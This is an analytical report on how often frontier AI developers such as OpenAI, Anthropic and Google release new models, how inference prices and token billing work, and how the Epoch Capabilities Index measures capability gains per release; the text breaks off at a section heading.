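# Release intervals and falling inference prices of frontier AI models: is a six-month cycle a stable trend?

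## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence model at or near the highest general capability available at its release. The best known are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which take in text (and often images) and produce text in reply. People who plan around these systems often assume that a new generation arrives about every six months, and that the price of using a given level of capability falls steeply each year. Both assumptions spread mainly through remarks by people in the industry, and both need more precise wording before anyone can test them against release dates and prices.

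### Training, inference and version numbers

A company makes a model by training it, which means adjusting a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. The first stage, pre-training, uses an enormous body of text and produces a base model. Post-training then adapts the base model for conversation, coding or long chains of reasoning. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. A developer pays for training once per model, but inference costs money with every request.

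Spending more on either training or inference can make a model perform better. In his essay *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under this rule, each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. If one step requires ten times the resources, two steps require a hundred times. The rule is loose because Altman gave no unit of intelligence, but it does explain why the same model can perform better with a larger inference budget.

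In this report, a version is one set of trained weights that a company releases with its own name and release date, such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7. A generation is all the versions that share a whole number in their name, so GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 belong to one generation. These definitions follow the names, which do not always match the engineering. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, described his teams' process in July 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. They gather several months of ideas about architecture and data, test which ones help, and use those in one very large training run. The version number usually refers to the base model that run produces. Interim updates under the same number are often post-training work on the same base. Google also makes smaller models, such as the Flash line, often by distillation, which means training a small model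 on the outputs of a large one.

A new model name may refer to a new base model, an update to an old one, or a cheaper variant. Counting releases by name mixes all three unless the counter decides beforehand which kinds to include.

### How providers bill for use

Providers count and bill text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF at about 125,000. The list price is the posted price per million tokens before discounts, with separate rates for input (what the user sends) and output (what the model writes). For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

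The bill also depends on caching and processing speed. Long conversations and documents pass through a model repeatedly, so providers store input they have already processed and charge less to reuse it. Each reuse is called a cache read. On most Claude models, storing a passage for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and a cache read costs a tenth of the normal input price. A passage that the model needs twice therefore costs 1.25 + 0.1 = 1.35 units instead of 2, so caching saves money from the first reuse. On Opus 5.5, a cache read costs a twentieth of the input price. Anthropic also halves its token prices for batch processing, which is for work that can wait, and doubles them for a fast mode on some models.

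Reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working towards an answer, matter more for newer models. The user pays for them at the output rate. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide by the software vendor eesel AI, lists Opus 5's $25 output price as "including thinking". Many providers let the customer choose how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five effort settings, from low to max, under a single set of token prices, so moving from low to max can greatly change the number of tokens but not the price per token.

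Anthropic works through a bill that shows how the parts combine. A one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, and the hosted session itself costs $0.08 an hour:

- input: 50,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 = $0.20
- output: 15,000 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.30
- session time: $0.08
- total: $0.58

If 40,000 of the input tokens are cache reads, the input charge drops to $0.048 and the total to $0.428, about 26% less. If a higher effort setting instead doubled the output to 30,000 tokens, with no caching, output would cost $0.60 and the session $0.88. The list price is the same in all three cases, but the cost per task, meaning the total bill for one completed piece of work, changes.

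The amount of text in a token depends on the model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and a company can change the tokenizer between versions. According to eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* guide, the tokenizer that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than its predecessors did. At an unchanged price per token, the same document would cost about 30% more to send.

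In all of these examples, only the developer and its cloud partners sell the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so any company with suitable hardware can host it and set its own price. The model may therefore have a dozen prices on the same day, and its price series depends on which company's price the analyst tracks.

### Where the six-month claim comes from

The six-month cycle is a rule of thumb with no single authoritative source, and the public remarks closest to it describe different things.

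When Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said it aimed to substantially improve the trade-off between intelligence, speed and cost "every few months". The goal included no number, and a cheaper model could meet it as well as a more capable one. In December of that year Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company's reasoning models o1 and o3 were only three months apart. He contrasted this with the older approach of scaling up pre-training, which he said produced a new model every one to two years.

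Hassabis came closest to the popular figure. Asked what it takes to get from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0, he said that a full training run and turning it into a product take "roughly six months or something". He was describing how long one version takes to make, which can differ from the time between releases. A company with six-month projects could release every three months if it started a new one that often, or less than twice a year if it left gaps between them. His figure is good evidence about production time at one developer in mid-2025 but weaker evidence about a cycle across the industry.

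In the same month, Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in an interview transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025) that model releases had gone from once a year to once every one to three months, thanks to better post-training. Hassabis was talking about whole new training runs, while Mann also counted the updates that post-training makes possible between them, so the two do not really contradict each other.

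People also credit Michael Gerstenhaber with the remark that the gaps between Claude releases had shrunk from six months to about two. Gerstenhaber was Anthropic's AI platform product lead when Fortune (2025) quoted him at the launch of Claude 4. Taken at face value, the remark is poor support for a six-month cycle, because six months was Anthropic's earlier pace. Even that earlier figure is doubtful. ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model puts the firm on a collision* reported at the time that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came only three months after the Claude 3 models.

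A speaker on the podcast *Mixture of Experts*, in a transcript hosted by Learning Library, saw a slowdown in the same Claude releases. He observed that Claude 3.5 came about three months after Claude 3, but Claude 4 took another year. He took this as part of an industry-wide slowing of major model generations. The panellists' guesses for Claude 5 ranged from a few months to more than a year. Mann would have pointed to the versions in between. They disagree about what counts as a release, so more data about Claude would not settle the question.

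### The tenfold price claim

The price claim has a much clearer source. Altman wrote that the cost of "a given level of AI falls about 10x every 12 months", in an essay that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog on 9 February 2025. Altman added that lower prices lead to much more use.

As a formula, if a level of capability costs P₀ today, its price after t months is

P(t) = P₀ × 10^(−t/12).

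A task that costs $1 now would cost 10 cents in a year and 1 cent in two. The price would fall about 17.5% a month and halve every 3.6 months. Over six months it would fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Altman compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. He gave the interval as 18 months, which works out to a factor of about 1.6 a year.

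His supporting example does not fit the rule well. He wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If that span is 15 months, the annual factor is 150^(12/15), or about 55; if it is 18 months, the factor is about 28. Both are several times the tenfold annual drop in the rule. The example also measures a different quantity. The rule concerns the lowest price of reaching a fixed level of performance. The example compares the token prices of two models and does not account for how well each performed or how many tokens each needed. The 150-fold figure is also worth checking against OpenAI's price lists, since a smaller and cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, went on sale about two months after GPT-4o.

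The tenfold figure may still be correct, but it is an executive's round number, so an estimate of the real rate has to come from elsewhere.

The price claim also partly depends on the release claim. The price of a fixed level of capability can fall because a provider cuts the price of an existing model, or because a new and cheaper model reaches the same level. Where new models account for most of the decline, prices fall in steps on release days rather than along the smooth curve in the formula. Someone who expects a 3.2-fold saving within six months is then assuming that a suitable model will be released in that time.

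### Three readings of "a six-month cycle"

The phrase can mean at least three things, and each can hold while the others fail.

The *version reading* is that a new version arrives every six months. Testing it requires deciding which versions count and which companies to include. If three companies each released a frontier model every six months, evenly staggered, a customer willing to switch between them would see a new one every two months, while a customer tied to one company would still wait six.

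On the *generation reading*, the whole number in a model's name goes up every six months. The podcast panel had this reading in mind, and the increases are easy to count. But the company chooses the number, so it can call a modest update a new generation or raise only the decimal for a new base model.

The *capability reading* is that frontier models improve by a fixed amount every six months, regardless of their names or the number of releases. This is the reading that matters for most planning, and it is the hardest to test because it requires a scale for measuring capability. Such scales are usually built from benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, but a benchmark cannot measure further improvement once models reach the top of it. Mann said that this happens within six to twelve months of a new benchmark's publication.

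The version and capability readings can give different results. Suppose the best model gains 12 points a year on some scale. With one release a year, each release adds 12 points and looks like a leap. With a release every three months, each adds 3 points and looks like a minor update, although the yearly gain is the same. Mann and his interviewer gave much the same explanation for why people keep announcing a plateau.

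Which reading matters depends on who is asking. Buyers need to know how soon a better or cheaper model will undercut a contract they sign today. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and other faults, need to know whether they can finish a study before the model goes out of use. Regulators need to know how quickly a rule written around today's models will become outdated. Forecasters use the release rate as evidence about the speed of AI progress. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, argued in June 2026 that if AI were helping to improve AI, even in a limited way, companies should be shipping models and products more often. The post *Plotting AI model release cadence* took up his claim because release data could prove it wrong. But it is risky to infer from more frequent releases that AI is helping to improve AI, because a company can also raise its release count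 by dividing the same progress among more releases.

The test therefore starts by counting releases under a fixed rule for what qualifies as one. The next step is to measure what each release adds, since a count alone cannot separate a major advance from a minor update. Both steps should come before asking whether the interval between releases is stable enough to plan on. Price comes last because tracking the price of a fixed level of capability requires a way to tell when a new model has reached that level.

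## Counting releases and the time between them

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and the next generation of Claude 383 days later. It released new versions of Opus every 70 days on average. If every Claude model is counted, including the small and cheap Haiku line, Anthropic released a new one about every 34 days. These figures cover the same company and largely overlapping periods, so they differ almost entirely because each uses a different definition of a release.

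### Choosing what to count

Generations are the easiest to count because the companies label them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page presents Fable 5 as the start of the company's fifth model generation, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "a new generation of intelligence". But a generation usually arrives one model at a time. Claude 5 began with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, was released on 24 July. Fable 5 came 383 days after Claude 4, and Opus 5 came 428 days after it.

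Counting flagship versions comes closer to what most people mean by a new model. A flagship is the most capable general-purpose model that a company sells to ordinary customers. But the flagship can move from one product line to another. Opus was Anthropic's top line until the company launched Fable 5, which it described as more capable than any model it had made generally available. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* then called Opus the "once-flagship" line. Anthropic kept updating both lines, and between 28 May and 9 November 2026 a new Opus or Fable appeared every 33 days on average. However, customers who used only Opus waited 57 days and then 60 for a new version, and those who used only Fable waited 84 and then 69.

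Mixing product lines can reverse the apparent direction of change. In the summer of 2026, a count of all Google's models would have shown releases speeding up, although its flagship line had stalled. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September, so the intervals in its Flash line shrank from 63 days to 23 and then 20. Its larger Pro models got no successor in that time. In *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, the Axios reporter Mills (2026) described a long gap at the top of Google's range while smaller, cheaper Flash models kept coming.

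Companies also replace a model's weights without giving it a new name. OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o in November 2024, six months after the original. Anthropic had released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet the month before. Neither update counts if a version must have its own name. Counting Anthropic's update would split the 249 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet into intervals of 124 and 125 days.

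### Choosing the date

A company may announce a model, open it to a few partners, sell it as a preview and only later declare it generally available, meaning it supports the model for ordinary commercial use. Each step has its own date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, records publication and release dates separately. For OpenAI's o3, these are 20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025, almost four months apart.

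Jason Wei's observation that o1 and o3 were only three months apart, one of the remarks behind the six-month claim, matches the 99 days between the launch of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the announcement of o3. But customers could not use o3 until 216 days, or about seven months, after that launch.

Google's preview system makes the choice harder still. According to Google's changelog for the Gemini API, which developers use to connect their software to the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared as a free experimental model on 25 March 2025 and as a paid preview on 4 April. New previews followed on 6 May and 5 June, and the model became generally available on 17 June. Google released its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, as a paid preview on 18 November 2025 and shut it down in March 2026 without declaring it generally available.

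There are at least three ways to measure what happened after Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- from its first experimental release to the Gemini 3 Pro preview: 238 days
- from its general availability to the Gemini 3 Pro preview: 154 days
- from its general availability to the next generally available flagship, Gemini 4 Argon: 483 days

The 154-day figure, about five months, runs from the end of one model's rollout to the start of another's, so it supports a six-month cycle less than it appears to. The other two figures compare the same stage of both rollouts. The 238-day figure is the relevant one for customers who build on previews. A bank or hospital whose rules exclude preview software waited 483 days.

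Some counts also use the dates in model identifiers, which can differ from the release dates. The identifier for Claude Opus 4.5 contains the date 1 November 2025, but Anthropic released the model on 24 November. Using the earlier date shortens the interval since Opus 4.1 from 111 days to 88.

### Flagship releases since GPT-3

The table dates each flagship model from the day it first became generally available to developers or paying subscribers, counting previews and experimental versions. Three OpenAI models are exceptions. GPT-3 is dated from its private beta, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI's preview announcement, and GPT-6 Astra from its launch, when only selected organisations had access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that subscribers and developers would get access to Astra "in the coming days".

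Claude release dates from August 2025 onward come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, and Gemini dates up to version 3.1 come from Google's changelog. The dates for Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. These notes record when Fable 5.2 arrived on Google's cloud, so Anthropic may have launched it slightly earlier. OpenAI dates from April 2025 to April 2026 come from Epoch AI's records. The later dates come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), a timeline that links to the companies' announcements and runs to 25 October 2026. Most of the older dates come from the companies' launch announcements.

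| Company | Flagship version | Date | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 (private beta) | 11 June 2020 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT) | 30 November 2022 | 902 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 6 November 2023 | 237 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 189 |
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (preview) | 27 February 2025 | 168 |
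| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (preview) | 26 June 2026 | 64 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 69 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | 14 March 2023 | – |
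| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 119 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1 | 21 November 2023 | 133 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 104 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 108 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 249 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
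| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 13 December 2023 | – |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (preview) | 9 April 2024 | 118 |
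| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 5 February 2025 | 302 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25 March 2025 | 48 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 November 2025 | 238 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 19 February 2026 | 93 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 236 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 28 |

The table depends on several judgements. It leaves out GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, cheaper models that OpenAI announced 19 and 26 days after Astra, although Woolf found that GPT-6.1 Sol performed about as well as Astra. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, after only three days on sale, and access returned on 1 July. Gemini 4 Argon has two plausible dates. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it for Google on 30 September as "rolling out soon", when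 only selected cybersecurity partners had it, and it became generally available 13 days later.

Carbon might count as an update to Argon instead of a new flagship, because Google is treating it as a replacement. Requests for Argon will go to Carbon automatically from 15 December 2026, according to Google's notice, as copied in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

The other large developers have released models less regularly. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and no comparable model until Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, about a year later. By November 2026 Google Cloud was offering three Muse models in preview. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and was still in the same generation more than 15 months later, when Grok 4.7 became generally available on Google Cloud on 27 October 2026. DeepSeek, which releases open-weight models, released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, 144 days after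 V3.2 on 1 December 2025.

### Intervals by generation

Measured by generation, the three companies started far apart and have ended up close together.

| Company | Step | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1,006 | 33.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 28.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 392 | 12.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 to Claude 2 | 119 | 3.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3 | 237 | 7.8 |
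| Anthropic | Claude 3 to Claude 4 | 444 | 14.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 to Claude 5 | 383 | 12.6 |
| Google | Gemini 1 to Gemini 2 | 364 | 12.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 | 342 | 11.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3 to Gemini 4 | 329 | 10.8 |

For Google, this table dates each generation from its first model of any size, so Gemini 2 begins with the experimental 2.0 Flash of 11 December 2024, eight weeks before 2.0 Pro. Dating each generation from its first Pro-class model instead gives much less regular intervals of 420, 286 and 329 days.

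None of the ten steps between generations took between four and seven months, so the six-month claim is wrong for all three companies if it refers to generations. The most recent steps took about a year (392, 383 and 329 days). These intervals may be similar partly because of chance or marketing calendars.

The direction of change also differs between companies, so one company's releases can mislead about the industry. OpenAI's generations have come faster, while the intervals between Anthropic's grew longer up to Claude 4. Claude 2 followed Claude 1 after four months, but Anthropic later released large improvements as 3.5 and 3.7, which delayed the next whole number. The podcast panel that inferred an industry-wide slowdown from the wait for Claude 4 was looking at Anthropic's longest interval.

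OpenAI's series also depends heavily on which date is used for GPT-3. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3's private beta, but only about 16 months after OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021.

### Intervals by version

The Opus line offers the cleanest series of versions, because Anthropic kept its name and its place in the product range fairly constant. Including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which came out on 24 July and 22 September 2026, the seven intervals are 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. The mean and the median are both 70 days, close to the two-month pace that Michael Gerstenhaber described at the launch of Claude 4. That pace fits the releases after his remark better than those before it, since flagship versions from Claude 1 to Claude Opus 4 came out every 133 days on average.

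The mid-sized Sonnet line has longer but steadier gaps between releases. Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5 came 130, 141 and 133 days after their predecessors, but Sonnet 5.5 came after only 90.

OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in six steps that averaged 65 days. Counting GPT-5.3 Codex as a seventh step lowers the average to 56 days. Individual intervals ranged from 28 to 98 days, so a customer who expected a new version every two months would often have been wrong by a month.

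OpenAI's earlier flagship releases did come about six months apart on average. The four intervals from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 were 237, 189, 122 and 168 days, an average of 179, and two of them were within about two weeks of half a year. Anyone judging the industry by OpenAI's flagships in 2023 and 2024 therefore had good reason to think releases came every six months. But the average depends on the end point chosen, and including the next interval, the 48 days to o3, lowers it to 153 days. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the average was 69 days.

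Google's average is also near six months, but only because much shorter and much longer intervals balance out. The six intervals from Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon were 118, 302, 48, 238, 93 and 236 days, which average 172 days, or 5.7 months. Each differed from six months by at least seven weeks. Leaving out the experimental 2.0 Pro raises the average to 207 days, and adding Carbon lowers it to 152. Demis Hassabis gave his figure of roughly six months when discussing the step from Gemini 2.5 to 3, which took 238 days from first release to first release.

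Some Opus releases two versions apart were also separated by about six months. Opus 4.5 came 186 days after Opus 4, and Opus 4.6 came 184 days after Opus 4.1. The pattern ended in 2026, when Opus 4.8 came only 112 days after Opus 4.6.

A record of completed releases leaves out planned models that were never released. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that the next major model would come in June. It was widely expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro. In late July, 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported that the model had missed its date and was still in testing with partners. Mills later reported that it never came out. If Google had released it on 30 June, the 236-day interval before Argon would have been two intervals, of 131 and 105 days. OpenAI's record likewise omits GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned release that the company scrapped over security problems.

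Leaving out the current, unfinished interval causes a related error. On 26 July 2026, Google had gone 157 days without a new Pro-class model, but its most recent completed interval was the 93 days between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. An average of only the completed intervals would have missed the delay. Any statistical test of regularity has to include the time since the last release as well as the completed intervals.

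### Why published counts disagree

Published counts of frontier releases range from a few a month to about twenty. The SwiftAlerts post *Plotting AI model release cadence* covers five developers, and *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) covers seven. An AI research tool automatically generated Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) from a public release tracker. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's blog post, uses the model catalogue of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. All four are useful mainly for showing how the definition used determines the count.

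| Count | What it includes | Developers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotting AI model release cadence* | Flagship models and major version changes | 5 | Early 2023 to June 2026 | 44 releases; faster at Anthropic and OpenAI only |
| Segreto | Flagship text and reasoning models; same-day launches count once | 7 | March 2023 to July 2026 | 67 releases; average gap 38, 29, 14 and then 8 days |
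| Keenable | Public frontier language models | 10 | June 2018 to July 2026 | 223 releases; a gap of 17.4 days in 2023, 6.6 in 2024 and 4.3 in 2025 |
| Tunguz | Models in the catalogue from major developers | Not listed | November 2025 to August 2026 | About 20 a month, with no upward trend |

Using these definitions, Segreto counted about 3.5 releases a month over roughly the first half of 2026, Keenable counted about 8, and Tunguz counted about 20.

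#### Mixing developers and product lines

Segreto's fall from 38 days to 8 comes from putting every developer's releases on one calendar. If developer *i* releases a model every *gᵢ* days on average, the average gap *G* in the combined series follows from

1/G = 1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + … + 1/gₙ.

If the number of developers releasing a model every 60 days rises from three to six, the average gap between releases across all of them falls from 20 days to 10, even though no developer has sped up. Segreto himself calls the industry figure largely a composition effect, meaning that it changes with the number of companies counted.

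Judging by his own figures, this seems to explain why the industry average is low better than why it has fallen since 2024. By his count, Anthropic's average gap between releases was 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's was 103, 52 and 35. Together, the two companies released a model every 55 days in 2024 and every 16 days in the first half of 2026, or 3.4 times as often. Over the same period, his average gap for the industry fell from 29 days to 8, making releases 3.6 times as frequent. New entrants make the industry gap much shorter than the one any single customer sees, but the two leading companies also released models much more often.

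Part of that increase comes from mixing product lines inside each company. Combining Opus, Sonnet and Fable in one series reproduces Anthropic's 29-day average from its release notes. Six launches from 5 February to 30 June 2026 span 145 days, or five gaps averaging 29 days. Opus versions alone were 56 days apart on average in the same months. Likewise, the 55-day average for 2025 matches the release notes only if the small Haiku 4.5 counts as a flagship.

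Segreto also puts 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The gap was about 33 months; 29 months is the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. He projects that the industry will release a frontier model every day by about 2029. This extrapolates from a series in which the number of developers, the number of product lines and the pace of each line all changed, so it gives little guidance about any one of them.

#### Acceleration at two developers of five

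*Plotting AI model release cadence* gives each developer its own line. Each line shows the number of releases in the previous four quarters, so a constant pace appears as a flat line. In the second quarter of 2026, the count was 6 for Anthropic, 5 for OpenAI, 4 for Google, 2 for DeepSeek and 0 for Meta. Anthropic's count had roughly tripled since the start of the series, and OpenAI's had more than doubled.

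The flagship release dates are consistent with the finding about the two leaders. OpenAI's flagship releases averaged 179 days apart from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and 69 days apart afterwards. Anthropic's averaged 133 days apart before Claude 4 and 64 days apart from Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5.

Its results for the other three developers are less reliable. Its rule excludes point releases, yet its examples of models that count include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The text describes DeepSeek as releasing quarterly, but an annual rate of 2 means one release every six months. It also reports a Google "sprint" in the second quarter of 2026, when Google's changelog lists new Flash models but no new Pro model. Meta's figure is zero only because it leaves out Muse Spark, which Epoch AI dates to 8 April 2026 and scores within two points of GPT-5.4 on its capability index. Segreto, writing in July, also described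 Meta as absent since Llama 4.

#### A flat rate since November 2025

Tunguz's flat rate seems to contradict the other counts. If release gaps halved every year, as Segreto's roughly do, monthly releases should have grown by about 70% over the nine and a half months Tunguz covers, but Artificial Analysis's catalogue shows no such growth.

The difference in scope explains some of this. The catalogue includes models of many sizes, so the total could stay at 20 a month while flagships made up a growing share. The difference in period matters more, because most of the fall in flagship intervals at OpenAI and Anthropic came before November 2025, when Tunguz's series starts. Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI's intervals have been 28, 84, 49, 64 and 69 days, with no clear further fall. Growth in Keenable's broader count also slowed, from 162% in 2024 to 53% in 2025 and a projected 12% or so in 2026, based on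 the first seven months. The counts are therefore compatible with a large increase in release frequency up to 2025 and a much slower one since.

Tunguz and Keenable also provide stricter series, which count a release only if it advances the frontier. Tunguz counts gains of at least three points on Artificial Analysis's index, and the median gap between them was about three and a half months. Keenable counts models that took the outright lead on a different index. The average of the latest five gaps in that series fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The two intervals differ because a release that beats the previous leader by a tenth of a point counts in Keenable's series but not in Tunguz's.

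## Measuring how much capability each release adds

Counting releases gives each one the same weight, even though some add much more capability than others. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 after intervals of 73 and 70 days. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, Opus 4.6 gained 5.9 points over its predecessor and Opus 4.7 gained 0.8. GPT-5.1 came 98 days after GPT-5 and scored slightly lower, while GPT-5.2 came 28 days later and gained 3.9 points.

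Weighting releases by what they add requires a scale that keeps working as models improve. Two such scales are ECI and the nonprofit METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. The choice of scale matters for 2026 because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster that year, while ECI kept to its earlier trend.

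### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as the leading models' scores bunch up near the maximum. Almost no benchmark is useful for comparing GPT-3 with GPT-5. Epoch AI points out that on most of the benchmarks where GPT-3 scored above a trivial level, scores were already close to 100% before GPT-5 came out.

ECI avoids this problem by linking 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates their relative difficulty from the models tested on more than one. If several models were tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one, their results indicate how much harder the newer one is. Epoch AI can then place a recent model tested only on the newer benchmark on the same scale as an early model tested only on the old one.

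The statistical method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's version, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

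| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a benchmark score from 20% to 80% takes 2 ln 4 / α capability points, which is about 35 for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, but it stops being informative sooner.

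Epoch uses a Bayesian model to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope together. The model produces a range of plausible values for each, and Epoch reports the average and a 90% credible interval. Benchmark scores are the only input, so Epoch does not assume that newer or more expensive systems are better. A system needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its exact level.

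Epoch AI sets the scale's units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. Only differences have meaning, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. A model that starts three points below a benchmark's difficulty and gains six points should go from about 35% to 65% on ARC-AGI, but only from 44% to 56% on WeirdML.

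#### From scores to a rate

One snapshot of Epoch AI's table, which covers models up to June 2026, lists GPT-5 (7 August 2025) at 150.00 and GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026) at 158.63.

- gain: 158.63 − 150.00 = 8.63 points
- time: 259 days
- rate: 8.63 × 182.6 / 259 = 6.1 points per six months

The interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.4 to 165.9. If GPT-5's score is fixed, as it is under Epoch's current method, the rate could be from 4.5 to 11.2 points per six months. The interval extends 7.3 points above the estimate but only 2.3 below it, probably because few benchmarks are hard enough to set a firm upper limit on the best models' scores.

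Over shorter periods, the uncertainty is larger than the gain. GPT-5.4, released 49 days before GPT-5.5, scores 156.2 with an interval from 153.7 to 163.8, which overlaps most of GPT-5.5's. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. In another of its snapshots, GPT-5.5 is at 158.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is at 156.6 instead of 155.1. That 1.5-point shift for Gemini is twice the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. ECI is precise enough to distinguish large gains from small ones, but not to rank two small gains.

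Estimates of the rate of improvement are more reliable over longer spans. Anthropic's models gained 17.9 points in the 383 days from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5, or 8.5 points per six months. Google's gained 8.9 points in the 247 days from the general release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 6.6 points per six months.

#### Whether the slope changed in 2024

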